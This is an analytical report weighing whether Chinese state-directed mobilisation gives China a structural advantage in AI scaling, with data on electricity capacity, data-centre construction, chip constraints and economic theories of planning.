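# Does state-directed mobilisation give China a structural advantage in AI scaling? The evidence on energy, infrastructure and permitting

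## The claim and the background needed to judge it

AI scaling means improving AI systems by using more computing power to train and run them. This happens in data centres, buildings full of specialised chips, and the largest draw as much electricity as a city. Few countries can supply many such sites at once. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 gigawatts of power by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average American power generation and 2.5% of China's, but half of France's and 90% of Britain's.

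The Chinese government steers capital, land, energy and firms towards chosen goals through plans, state-owned companies, subsidies and orders, a practice known as state-directed mobilisation. American companies mostly choose their own projects and then look for power and permission to build. Observers disagree about whether state-directed mobilisation gives China a structural advantage. An advantage is structural if it comes from lasting features of a country's institutions or industry and a rival cannot remove it within a few years by spending money or changing a rule.

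### The claim and the main reply

The strong form of the claim is that China will outscale the United States in AI because its government can plan. On this view, planners build power stations and transmission lines ahead of demand, so electricity is already available for new data centres. Officials quickly approve the projects they want, and neighbours can do little to stop them. The leadership can also pool the country's chips in one national effort, whereas American chips are split among competing companies.

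Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds very large American sites, told the World Economic Forum in 2026 that soon "we'll be producing more chips than we can turn on — except for China" (quoted in Asia Times). David Fishman, an analyst of Chinese electricity, has made the planning argument in more detail. *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025) reports his view that the Chinese state funds strategic sectors before demand appears and accepts that some projects will fail. American investors, by contrast, want their money back in three to five years, too soon for power projects that can take a decade. On local consent, CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* (2026) contrasts the opposition that American firms face with "smooth sailing" for Chinese ones.

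The best-known version of the claim came from Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, who said "China is going to win the AI race." *Is China about to win the AI race?* (Nolan, 2025) records both the remark and Huang's retreat from it. A month later, at an event at the Washington think tank CSIS, he compared the two countries at each layer of the AI industry (*NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI*, 2025). He said that China has twice as much energy as the United States and builds far faster ("They can build a hospital in a weekend"), but that the United States is "generations ahead" on chips.

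Some of these people want something from Washington. In a letter to the White House science office on behalf of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, Lehane (2025) warned of an "electron gap" with China and asked for tax credits, loan guarantees and faster permits. Huang used the CSIS event to argue against leaving the Chinese market to Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival. They may well be right about Chinese power stations, but their statements are weak evidence of it.

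The main reply is that China has enough electricity but too few chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* states that China has "No Power Constraints, just Silicon Constraints". Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* names two obstacles. American export controls on chipmaking equipment make it more expensive for China to mass-produce chips, and the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. The Daily Star's *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings* cites the brokerage Bernstein as saying that China has so far lagged the United States in bringing new computing power online.

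Li Xuanmin, a reporter for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called electricity Washington's "shortest stave" in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (2026), an apt image for this dispute. A barrel holds water only up to its shortest stave. Economists call an input that limits output in this way the binding constraint, and adding more of the other inputs doesn't raise output until that constraint is eased. A country with enough power for 100,000 chips but only 60,000 chips can run 60,000, even if it doubles its power supply.

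The claim and the reply are mostly about different countries. Musk and Lehane are talking about what holds back the United States, SemiAnalysis about what holds back China, and both could be right today. For China to pull ahead, electricity has to keep limiting American firms while chips stop limiting Chinese ones. Ostrovsky doubts that electricity will keep limiting American firms. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an Epoch AI guide from July 2026, Ostrovsky writes that US supply will "probably" keep up with data centres, since firms that can afford the chips can afford to pay for power.

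A national effort would not solve China's chip shortage either, because pooling chips does not make more of them. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, assumes that China holds 15% of the world's AI computing power and gathers two-thirds of it into a single project. That project would have 10% of the world total, less than the 15 to 20% the forecast gives the leading American company.

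### What a data centre needs

Training a leading model takes around 10^26 calculations on hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Ostrovsky, and developers use several times that much computing again on experiments and models they never release. Answering users' requests, which engineers call inference, takes little computing per request but continues for as long as people use the model.

Chips are the largest cost of an AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group estimates the size of data centres, assumes a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of computers, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for the building, land and utility works. Electricity costs little by comparison. Cheap Chinese power therefore probably matters less for AI than having power ready when the chips arrive, because leaving chips idle is very expensive.

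A cabinet of current Nvidia chips in an AI data centre uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data centre, and air cannot carry that much heat away. Operators therefore run liquid past the chips and put large chillers or cooling towers outside the building. They also need a substation and, usually, rows of diesel generators for backup.

Sources disagree about whether a data centre's remoteness hampers inference. *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, an article in the Australian think-tank journal The Strategist, argues that inference needs fast connections and that remote Chinese sites lack the necessary fibre. Epoch AI argues that distance hardly matters for language models, because a signal travels the 2,500 kilometres from Texas to New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, while a model takes about ten seconds to write a thousand words. Both arguments can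 be right, since a remote site may have too little fibre even if its distance alone would not be a problem.

The two countries differ most visibly in spending. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) put the biggest American technology companies' spending on computing clusters that year at about $670 billion, or about 2% of US GDP. Damien Ma (2026), also writing for Carnegie, describes China as underinvesting in data centres by comparison.

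### The units

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gigawatt (GW) | A rate of producing or using electricity; 1,000 megawatts (MW) | Seattle draws about 1 GW on average |
| Terawatt-hour (TWh) | An amount of electricity over a period | 1 GW running all year makes 8.76 TWh |
| Nameplate capacity | A power plant's maximum output in ideal conditions | A solar farm with a 1 GW rating counts as 1 GW, even at night |
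| Firm capacity | The part of nameplate capacity that planners can count on when demand peaks | If they can count on 0.1 GW from that farm, its firm capacity is 0.1 GW |
| Reserve margin | Generating capacity above peak demand, as a percentage of peak demand | 115 GW of capacity and a 100 GW peak give 15% |
| Curtailment | Wind or solar output that operators discard because the grid cannot take it | A wind farm that could make 100 units and delivers 90 has 10% curtailment |
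| IT power | Electricity available to the computers, without cooling and other overheads | 100 MW of IT power means a site of roughly 120 to 150 MW |
| H100-equivalent | Computing power equal to one Nvidia H100 chip | 1,000 chips, each half as fast as an H100, count as 500 |
| Utilisation | The share of installed data-centre capacity in use | 300 busy racks out of 1,000 give 30% |

The size of China's reserve margin depends on whether it is measured in nameplate or firm capacity. Fishman told Roytburg that the margin has never dipped below 80 to 100%, against about 15% on American regional grids, but he did not specify which kind of capacity he was counting. If it is nameplate, every new solar farm raises the margin by its full rating, regardless of how much it produces on a winter evening.

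Epoch AI calculates a site's H100-equivalents by adding up the peak 8-bit operations per second of all its chips and dividing by 1.979 × 10^15, the figure for one H100. The result needs careful interpretation because it measures only theoretical peak arithmetic speed and leaves out memory, networking and software. Epoch AI describes weak software as one of China's handicaps.

### From bare ground to running chips

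The data-centre company VNET is building a campus at Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, and Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* reconstructs its history from satellite images. In March 2024 VNET announced its signing ceremony with the municipal government and Shandong Hi-Speed Holdings, an investment company, and land clearing began the same month. By February 2025 five buildings were standing, with chillers in place but roofs unfinished. Builders completed the first building in April. Epoch AI allows three months to install racks, cables and chips, so it estimates that the first chips were running in July 2025, about fifteen months after clearing began. Three more buildings had followed by December, when the campus had 221 MW of IT power and an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents.

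Satellite images can't show which chips are in the halls, so Epoch AI estimates that they are Huawei's Ascend 910C. It also guesses that the halls serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but marks this as speculative.

A data centre can be delayed at any stage. Before clearing the site, the developer needs land and permits, which in the United States normally include an air-quality permit because backup diesel generators pollute. The developer then needs a grid connection. The wait for electricity, called the "time to power", can last longer than construction. *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies. Some developers avoid the wait with on-site power, also called behind-the-meter power, usually from gas turbines next to the data centre. After that,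 the chips have to arrive, and there has to be demand for them.

Construction at Ulanqab has also been delayed. VNET's first five buildings took roughly a year each from clearing to operation. Workers cleared the ground for the next four in late 2024, but none was structurally complete by mid-2026, and Epoch AI now expects them to take about two years. The images do not show why. A shortage of chips would support the main reply to the claim, and a late grid connection would count against the idea that electricity is readily available. VNET may also have lacked tenants or money.

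American construction is also not always as slow as Huang suggested. He said it takes about three years to go from groundbreaking to a working AI supercomputer. Epoch AI puts the time at around two years for OpenAI's very large campus in Abilene, Texas, and xAI brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days using gas turbines.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the Abilene site has 1.02 million H100-equivalents on 824 MW of IT power, or about 1,240 per megawatt. Ulanqab has about 560 per megawatt. With chips like Ulanqab's, China needs more than twice as much electricity for the same amount of computation. Abundant power therefore helps China in one respect, by making inefficient chips tolerable, provided that Chinese firms can get enough of them.

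### Who does what in each country

China's central planners set national economic goals in the Five-Year Plan, now the fifteenth (2026 to 2030), and plans for individual sectors follow. Damien Ma points out that the energy plan of June 2026 explicitly links electricity to computing, apparently so that computing will absorb surplus renewable power. Provinces and cities then compete for the projects with subsidies, cheap rent and tax breaks. Two state-owned companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, run the transmission network in most of the country. The state also owns China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom, the three big telecom carriers listed in MERICS's *Digital connectivity*. The Star's *China sees glut of AI data centres* (2024) names local governments, state carriers and private investors as the funders of data centres. Private technology firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance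 develop the leading models and need most of the chips. "The Chinese state" is thus several bodies with their own budgets and ambitions, and Beijing depends on them to carry out its plans.

The United States has no equivalent of the central planner. Utilities, many of them private companies regulated by states, deliver power and connect new customers. In much of the country, regional grid operators such as ERCOT in Texas run the wholesale market under differing rules. Some regions pay power plants a fee based on forecast demand, while others pay only for electricity delivered, according to ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026). Under the first system, a data centre can raise household bills before it is built. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees transmission between states. States and local authorities issue the permits, and they answer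 to voters. Hsiao (2026), in *AI's bottleneck has shifted from chips to infrastructure*, reported that the Digital Gateway project in Virginia was cancelled. DIGITIMES's *China's AI data center catch-up hinges on three US policy scenarios* (2026) treats the result of the Texas governor's election in November as a new uncertainty for developers there. Technology firms choose and finance the projects, often splitting a project among several companies. At Abilene, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, Crusoe builds the site, Oracle owns the hardware and OpenAI uses it.

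### Two questions

It is harder to establish whether state direction gives China an advantage in AI scaling than whether China has an advantage at all. Counts of power stations, finished data halls and H100-equivalents help show whether the advantage exists, but they cannot identify its cause, because different causes could produce the same totals. According to Fishman, China's electricity demand grows each year by more than Germany's entire annual consumption, and a country with that much growth has to build under any government. Ostrovsky notes that American demand barely rose for decades, so American utilities had little reason to add capacity under any system. Crediting state direction requires comparisons, such as between provinces that planners favoured and provinces they passed over, or between projects under state orders and similar projects that private firms chose for themselves.

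State-directed mobilisation could also work as intended without giving China much advantage in AI. Planners might fill Inner Mongolia with well-powered data centres on schedule but have too few chips to put in them.

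## How state direction could speed up or slow down AI scaling, and what each view predicts

A short formula expresses the binding constraint for AI. A country can use roughly the smaller of two amounts, the computing its chips could do and the computing its electricity could support:

usable compute = min(C, P × e)

where C is the country's stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents, P is the IT power available to them in megawatts, and e is the number of H100-equivalents that one megawatt can run.

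Suppose a country has 100,000 H100-equivalents and 400 MW of power, and each megawatt can run 500 of them. It has enough power for 200,000, so doubling the power would add no computing, while doubling the number of chips would double its computing. If the country instead had 300,000 H100-equivalents and the same 400 MW, 100,000 of them would be idle. More chips would then add no computing, but another 200 MW would let it run all 300,000.

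The figure of 500 H100-equivalents per megawatt is close to what Chinese sites achieve. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of IT power, or about 480 per megawatt. In a comparison of Huawei and Nvidia, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million. At Horinger's rate, Huawei's output for the year would need less than 2 GW. At the rate of OpenAI's Abilene site, Nvidia's would need more than 18 GW. Both results are rough, because newer chips do more per watt and Nvidia sells to many countries. Even so, Chinese planners could easily power a year of Huawei's chips, though anyone would find it hard to power a year of Nvidia's.

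Analysts disagree about which input most limits AI scaling in the United States. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* assumes it is electricity. CSIS's *The Rise of "Watt's Law"* goes further and proposes that AI capability grows with available power multiplied by gains in efficiency, measured in tokens (the fragments of text that models process) per joule of energy. That rule applies only when power is the limit, because it has no term for the number of chips. Some evidence suggests that chips are also scarce outside China. According to Epoch AI, the four largest chip designers used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and of its main advanced packaging capacity in 2025. HBM is the stacked memory beside the processor in most leading AI chips, and packaging joins the two.

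National totals also don't show mismatches between sites. If one site has chips for 100 units of computing and power for 50, and another has the reverse, the country has enough of each input for 150 units but can run only 100. Matching chips with power is one of the jobs a planner might do better than a market.

### How state direction could speed scaling up

The best argument for planning is that it can avoid delays. A transmission line can take several times as long to build as a data centre, so a utility that waits for a signed customer before it starts building will deliver late. In a financial model by the Carnegie Endowment, a one-year delay costs an American facility more than doubling its electricity price would. Moderate tariffs on servers cost about a third as much as the delay, and losing typical state tax incentives costs about 60% as much.

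A government that builds power plants ahead of demand reduces the risk that data centres will have to wait for electricity, but some of the plants may stand idle. Because chips cost so much more than the electricity they use, avoiding delays could justify quite a lot of idle capacity. A private utility may still refuse to build early, because it would bear the risk of idle plants while the data centre's owner got most of the benefit. State planning is one way to solve this problem, but technology firms could also solve it by paying for the plants themselves. Building early therefore gives China a lasting advantage only if American firms can't or won't do so.

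Cheap state credit helps most with long-lived assets. A hypothetical borrower paying 3% interest instead of 8% would have annual payments about 43% lower on a power line financed over 30 years, but only about 13% lower on servers financed over five. Servers and other IT equipment make up the bulk of an AI data centre's cost and sell at similar prices worldwide, so the Carnegie Endowment concludes that subsidies have to be very large to matter much. Cheap credit therefore does more for China's grid than for its AI companies, which may not even receive it. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan named capital and large-scale computing as constraints on Chinese AI.

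Land is a small part of the cost in any country, so the benefit of state control over it would again be speed. OODA Loop's *'Stargate of China' plan emerges to challenge US as AI superpower* reports that builders are turning rice fields on a 760-acre island in the Yangtze, at Wuhu, into server farms. A private developer who wanted the same island would have to bargain with whoever held rights to it, and a single holdout could delay the project.

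Local governments hold most of the power to assemble land. Xu (2011), in *The Fundamental Institutions of China's Reforms and Development*, describes China as a "regionally decentralized authoritarian" system. The central government appoints and promotes officials, but provinces, cities and counties run most of the economy and influence or directly control land, energy, firms and finance. A city that wants a data centre can often offer a site, electricity and a loan together.

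The same system makes it easier to override local objections. Voters in a federal democracy can remove a mayor who approves a noisy data centre near their homes, whereas a Chinese mayor answers to superiors, who may care more about investment than noise. Xu counts the failure to respond to citizens' preferences among the system's faults, but it would be hard to correct that failure without slowing construction.

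Overriding objections saves time only where objections cause the delay. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* calls China a "command economy" that can push past worries about job losses and intellectual property, but expects this to help with applying AI in factories and robots. The same essay says the United States has a tenfold lead in computing power.

State direction could also speed up building by coordinating the grid with data centres. Utilities and data centre developers each hesitate to build before the other does, and a planner can order both to start. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, accepts that gains from coordination are among the most enduring arguments for central authority, but adds that coordination almost always brings delay, because some people have to wait for others to make their decisions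 and pass them on. Such delays probably do more harm when conditions change quickly. On this reasoning, central coordination suits power lines much better than chips, because a substation will still be useful in 2040, whereas a choice of AI chip may look bad after two years.

### Pooling compute in one national project

A government might also gain by merging computing power that its companies hold separately. The AI Futures Project examined this possibility. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and it expected these shares to hold through 2027. Each country's chips are split among many owners. Google had about 15% of the world total and used some of it for other things, OpenAI had 5 to 10%, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had barely 1%. Merging two-thirds of China's chips would create a project with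 10% of the world total, ten times DeepSeek's share. The forecasters expected the leading American project to stay ahead even then, with its share rising from 10–15% to 15–20% as companies concentrated their chips without any government order.

The result depends most on China's share of the world's chips. If China pooled all its chips, it would have 15% of the world total, the bottom of the American range. If it pooled two-thirds of them, it would need a national share of between 22.5 and 30% to match the American leader. The forecasters thought such a rise unlikely because Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025 and paying about 60% more for the same computing power. Those two figures imply that China was buying about one-sixth as much computing power as America, slightly less than the one-fifth it already had. If Astral Codex Ten is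 right that the American lead is tenfold, and the American share is still 75%, a Chinese project that pooled two-thirds of the country's chips would have only 5% of the world total.

The calculation also depends on how scattered American chips remain. The AI Futures Project describes its assumptions as conservative, including that China centralises "almost all" of its compute, but the two-thirds figure is much lower than that. If China centralised 90%, its project would have 13.5%, which is below the forecast for the American leader but within the 10 to 15% that the leader had at the time. Pooling could therefore bring China roughly level with the largest American company if American chips did not become more concentrated, though the United States would still have far more in total.

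Merged chips probably wouldn't work as well as a cluster that one company designed for itself, though all of this assumes they would. Huawei's chips use its own CANN software and Nvidia's use CUDA, and a training run across both kinds, in several provinces, would be slow and fragile. Experiments and inference are easier to spread out. Beijing's most relevant attempt to link distant data centres is the Eastern Data, Western Computing programme, which is far looser than the project the forecasters imagined.

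A merger would also mean taking chips from rival companies. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, describes Chinese AI as "a fiercely competitive commercial ecosystem" and says that neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025. A national project in 2024 might well have given DeepSeek's chips to somebody else. Graylin accepts that the state can direct these firms when it thinks vital interests are at stake, so pooling remains possible.

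### How state direction could slow scaling down

The Hungarian economist János Kornai gave the classic account of why state-backed firms waste money. *The Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, 1986) defines a firm's budget constraint as soft when another institution, typically the state, will pay if the firm spends more than it earns. The help can come as a subsidy, a tax exemption or an easy loan. The more likely the firm thinks a rescue is, the less it responds to prices. Kornai studied Hungary, Yugoslavia and China, which were then introducing market reforms.

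In a hypothetical example, a data hall costs 100 million yuan to build and has a 30% chance of bringing in 200 million and a 70% chance of bringing in only 20 million. A firm that bears its own losses expects to lose 26 million (0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 80) and doesn't build. If the firm expects the city to cover four-fifths of any loss, it would lose only 16 million in the bad case. It then expects to gain about 19 million and builds, even though the firm and the city together still expect to lose 26 million.

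When a data centre opens, wasteful overbuilding is hard to tell apart from sensible building ahead of demand, because in both cases the state has paid for capacity that may stand empty. The difference depends on whether the data centres fill up later and what happens to those that don't. Guriev (2018), in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*, argues that officials prefer to keep a failing state firm afloat in the hope that it recovers, because selling it would mean admitting the loss and their own failure. If that holds for data centres, owners who can't make good use of empty ones will keep them for longer than private owners would.

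Soft budgets are especially damaging when chips are the scarce input. Kornai notes that under certain conditions they can generate excess demand. A state firm that doesn't worry much about price may buy chips it has little use for, leaving fewer for AI labs that could use them. The country would then get less useful work from the same stock of chips. The theory gives only the direction of this effect, so estimating the size of past losses requires studies of Chinese industrial policy.

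Competition between officials can both speed up and slow down AI scaling. In *Political turnover and economic performance*, Li and Zhou (2005) found that top provincial leaders with better economic performance between 1979 and 1995 were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their jobs. Ambitious officials therefore have a reason to attract investment quickly, which may explain some of China's building speed even without a national plan. The data are decades old, and they don't show that building a data centre helps an official's career today as much as building a factory did then.

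The harm comes from rivalry, because two mayors competing for one promotion each have a reason not to help the other's firms. Fang, Li and Wu (2023), in *Tournament-Style Political Competition and Local Protectionism*, tested this on Chinese cities between 2003 and 2019. They estimated each mayor's chance of promotion from the city's economic record and characteristics such as the mayor's age, education, time in office and political ties, and treated mayors with similar chances as close rivals. When the gap between the chances of two mayors in the same province widened by one standard deviation, meaning weaker rivalry, contracts between one city's government and the other city's firms rose by 3% and investment between the cities rose by 4%.

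Neighbouring cities have many other reasons to trade or not, so Fang and colleagues also compared pairs of adjacent cities. Mayors compete for promotion only with others in the same province. The same widening raised contracts by 3% and investment by 10% in pairs within one province, but the effect disappeared in pairs across a provincial border. This is good evidence that the promotion contest itself causes the favouritism, although the 3% effect on contracts is modest.

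In AI, too many cities would probably build their own data centres and buy from their own suppliers. Ten clusters of 10,000 chips are much less useful for training a leading model than one cluster of 100,000. Xu adds that officials with several tasks may neglect those that don't count in the contest. A superior can more easily see that a data centre has been built than whether anyone uses it.

An older objection to planning is that central planners have poor information. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that much of the knowledge an economy needs concerns "particular circumstances of time and place", such as an idle machine or a surplus that someone could use. People on the spot have this knowledge, but they cannot pass it to a central authority as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in location and quality. A target in racks or H100-equivalents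 has this weakness because it ignores software and networking.

In Hayek's account, prices get around the problem because people can respond to them without knowing why they changed. If tin becomes scarce and its price rises, users cut back even if they never learn which mine closed. Huawei has made a comparable adjustment to the shortage of HBM, one that a ministry in Beijing would have had trouble working out from production figures. Epoch AI infers that one version of Huawei's Ascend 950 chip uses slower but more plentiful memory and is intended for the stage of inference where the model processes a user's request, which needs less memory bandwidth. The scarce HBM goes into another version, for work that needs it more.

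China's system partly avoids the problem Hayek described, because it leaves many decisions to local governments, which Xu argues know local conditions better than the centre does. But while a city government knows its land and grid, it is less likely to know how much computing ByteDance will want in two years, or on which chips. Hayek also wrote that planning would be much less formidable if planners could set detailed plans for long periods and stick to them, which is more feasible for electricity supply than for AI. If he is right, state direction should work better for power than for computing. That fits the common description of China as having plenty of electricity but too few good chips, although export controls would produce the same pattern.

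Centralisation can also let a single error affect the whole country. Sah compares officials to investment managers who are equally likely to choose well. If one manager invests all the money, the average return is the same as with n independent managers, but the variance is n times as large. A highly centralised country can thus do very well or very badly, and its successes alone are little evidence of whether centralisation is a good idea.

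Delegating to the provinces reduces the risk only if they make their own judgements. With n provinces whose errors have correlation ρ, the variance is ρ + (1 − ρ)/n of what it would be under a single manager. For mainland China's 31 provincial-level governments, that is about 3% if their errors are unrelated and 52% if the correlation is 0.5. When Beijing names computing as a priority and every province responds by building data centres, the country is much closer to making one large bet than 31 small ones. American technology companies are under no such direction, but they copy each other, so their bets are also far from independent.

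How a system makes decisions also affects which mistakes it makes. *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, by Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, shows that hierarchies reject more good projects than decentralised systems, or "polyarchies", which accept more bad ones. Suppose each of two reviewers approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. If a project needs both approvals, as in a hierarchy, 64% of good projects and 9% of bad ones go ahead. If either approval is enough, as in a polyarchy, the figures are 96% and 51%.

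China seems to use both arrangements. Many local governments can approve a data centre, so the theory predicts that too many will be built. But purchases of advanced American chips need approval from the central government. Graylin (2026) reports that Beijing required companies to get permission to buy Nvidia's H200 chip even after Washington allowed the sale, and that remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested that none had been sold. Local governments could therefore approve data centres that stand empty while Beijing blocks chip purchases that would have been worthwhile.

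### Telling the views apart

In the limiting-input model, political approval and the economy matter because they can change C or P. If Beijing refuses to let firms import chips, C falls, however much money and electric power the firms have. A slowdown could lower both C and P, because firms and governments would have less to spend. To tell these cases from a plain chip shortage, we need to know whether no one would sell the chips, Beijing refused them, or the buyers couldn't pay.

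An ageing population would reduce the number of engineers. The AI Futures Project doubts that this matters much compared with chips. In its model of automated AI research, multiplying the number of top researchers by 1,000 speeds up progress only 25-fold, because the researchers run short of computing power for their experiments. The figure is a modelled estimate rather than a measurement, but it suggests that a gradual loss of workers would hold China back only once chips were plentiful.

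The size of China's industry is a rival explanation to state direction. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) attributes China's structural advantage to a protected home market and vast production capacity. Factories that mass-produce transformers and cooling equipment would speed up the construction of private data centres as much as state ones. The two explanations overlap, because state policy helped create that capacity and protects the home market. Still, if China retreated from planning, it could keep an advantage based on existing factories but would lose one based on government orders.

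Comparing state-built and private sites in China would hold the factories, the national market and most of the rules constant. The sites should be of similar size and in the same province, since a favoured builder may get the best location. Private sites can also involve the state to some degree. VNET's campus at Ulanqab, for example, began with an agreement with the city government. If private sites open as fast as state-built ones, the cause is probably something they share, which could still include help from local officials.

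Comparisons with other countries can test the effects of factors that all Chinese sites share. Texas has private developers and a competitive electricity market, so it shows how fast companies can build with little central planning. The Gulf monarchies combine strong state direction with much smaller manufacturing industries than China's. If state direction is enough by itself, they should build quickly too, although oil money and access to American chips complicate the comparison. The sites compared again have to be similar in size, because larger ones can take longer to build. Abilene took longer than Ulanqab's first halls, but it is several times larger.

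| View | Would support it | Would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power binds the United States | American firms store chips they have already received because their sites lack electricity | Firms find power for every chip they can buy, and finished sites with electricity wait for chips |
| Chips bind China | Chinese halls with working power connections stand empty, then fill soon after new chips arrive | Chinese firms leave usable chips idle because they cannot get electricity |
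| State direction is the cause (within China) | State-built sites get power and open sooner than private sites of similar size in the same province | Private sites open just as fast, including those with little help from officials |
| State direction is the cause (between countries) | China and the Gulf states both build faster than Texas at similar size | Texas keeps pace with China, or the Gulf states build slowly despite strong state direction |
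| Political approval binds | Beijing blocks chips that firms can pay for and power, and computing in use jumps once it allows them | Beijing approves the purchases and firms still buy few chips |
| Economy or population binds | Firms with permission to buy available chips cut their orders because money or customers run short, or leave chips idle for lack of engineers | Spending on AI keeps rising through a slowdown, and firms keep their chips busy as the workforce shrinks |

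## National electricity statistics: capacity, spare supply and price

China's power stations had a combined nameplate capacity of 4,160 GW at the end of October 2026, 10.9% more than a year earlier. Solar made up 1,330 GW of that and wind 710 GW. These figures come from China's National Energy Administration (NEA), as reported by the business newspaper 每日经济新闻 in *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026). China generated 10,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, which Yew and Wen put at 2.4 times American output. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) expects American power companies to generate about 4,390 TWh in 2026, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026).

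Huang was therefore about right to say that China has twice as much energy. But factories and homes already use most of it, so AI growth depends on how much more electricity China can produce and whether it can reach the data centres.

### How much China added in 2025

Published figures for the generating capacity China added in 2025 range from about 420 to 550 GW, mostly because they cover different things. Bloomberg's *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk as Key to AI Race* (2026) reports the NEA's figure of 543 GW. Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026) gives "over 430 million kilowatts" (430 GW), but for wind and solar alone. pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026) splits that into 315 GW of solar and 119 GW of wind.

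The 445 GW in The Star's *The AI boom needs electricity, but Western grids are strained* (2026) covers only January to November. In December, total installed capacity rose from 3,790 GW, the end-of-November figure in Xinhua's *China's installed power capacity sees steady expansion* (2025), to 3,890 GW. The China Electricity Council (CEC), the power industry's association, gives 550 GW for the full year, according to the state television report *我国新能源新增发电量占全社会新增用电量97.1%* (丁, 孙 and 杨, 2026). The 420 GW figure may be a mix-up with China's 2030 target for long-distance transmission capacity, which China Daily (2026) gives as 420 GW.

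The best figure for added capacity is 543 GW. It fits the growth in the NEA's total, which rose by 16.1%, or about 540 GW, to 3,890 GW. IEEE ComSoc's *China vs U.S* wrongly assigns the 543 GW to 2024.

That pace has not lasted. China's total capacity rose by only 270 GW in the first ten months of 2026, and the CEC expects about 400 GW for the whole year, according to Sxcoal's *China 2026 H2 power demand to rise 5-6% YoY* (2026). Yew and Wen report an official target of 1,500 GW for the five years to 2030, or 300 GW a year. The research firm BloombergNEF projects more than 3,400 GW over five years, or about 680 GW a year, a quarter above the 2025 record. Compared with the 400 GW expected for 2026, the official target looks low and BloombergNEF's projection looks high.

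The United States added 53 GW of generating capacity in 2025, its most since 2002, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Developers planned another 86 GW for 2026, but only 6.3 GW of that was gas. Solar, batteries and wind made up nearly all the rest.

### From nameplate capacity to usable power

The headline ratio for 2025 is about ten to one, but the two totals cover different things. The American total includes 15 GW of batteries, which store electricity rather than generate it and which the NEA reports separately. It also leaves out rooftop solar, which the Chinese total includes. GreentechLead's *US Renewable Energy Hits 26% of Electricity in 2025* (2026) puts small-scale American solar at another 6.3 GW. With both corrections, the United States added about 44 GW and the ratio is about twelve to one.

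The next step is to estimate how much electricity the new plants can make in a year. Xinhua reports that wind and solar supplied 22% of Chinese output in 2025, or about 2,330 TWh. Their capacity averaged about 1,620 GW over the year, so each gigawatt produced about 1.44 TWh, or 16% of what it would make running flat out. All other plants together produced about 4.14 TWh per gigawatt. At those rates:

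- 434 GW of new wind and solar × 1.44 TWh = 625 TWh
- 109 GW of other new plants × 4.14 TWh = 451 TWh

China's additions could thus generate about 1,080 TWh a year. Reasonable annual yields for the American plants are 2.1 TWh per gigawatt for solar farms, 1.4 for rooftop panels, 3.0 for wind and 5.0 for the remaining plants, which are probably mostly gas. At those yields, the American plants would generate about 107 TWh a year.

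China added about 110 GW of firm capacity if planners count solar at zero, because demand can peak after sunset, wind at 10% of its rated capacity, and everything else at 90%. These assumptions are close to the CEC's view of 2026. According to *中电联发布2026年电力供需预测报告* (廖, 2026), a newspaper report on the CEC's annual forecast, more than 400 GW of new plants would add only about 100 GW of "effective" generating capacity.

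| Additions in 2025, without batteries | China | United States | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nameplate capacity | 543 GW | 44 GW | 12 to 1 |
| Expected yearly output | 1,080 TWh | 107 TWh | 10 to 1 |
| Firm capacity | 110 GW | 5 GW | 22 to 1 |

The conversion cuts the Chinese figure by four-fifths but does little to improve the US position relative to China, because American developers also built mostly solar. Counting American batteries at 60% of their rating would help the United States more, adding 9 GW of firm capacity and lowering the ratio to about eight to one, though that leaves out China's batteries. China leads in new generation on all of these measures.

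Actual output grew by much less than 1,080 TWh. Our World in Data (2026) puts the increase in 2025 at almost 500 TWh, nearly all from wind and solar, while coal output fell slightly. Many of the new plants opened late in the year. Customers also didn't want more electricity than was generated, so older plants ran less. In the first ten months of 2026 the average Chinese plant ran for the equivalent of 2,406 hours at full power, 214 fewer than a year earlier.

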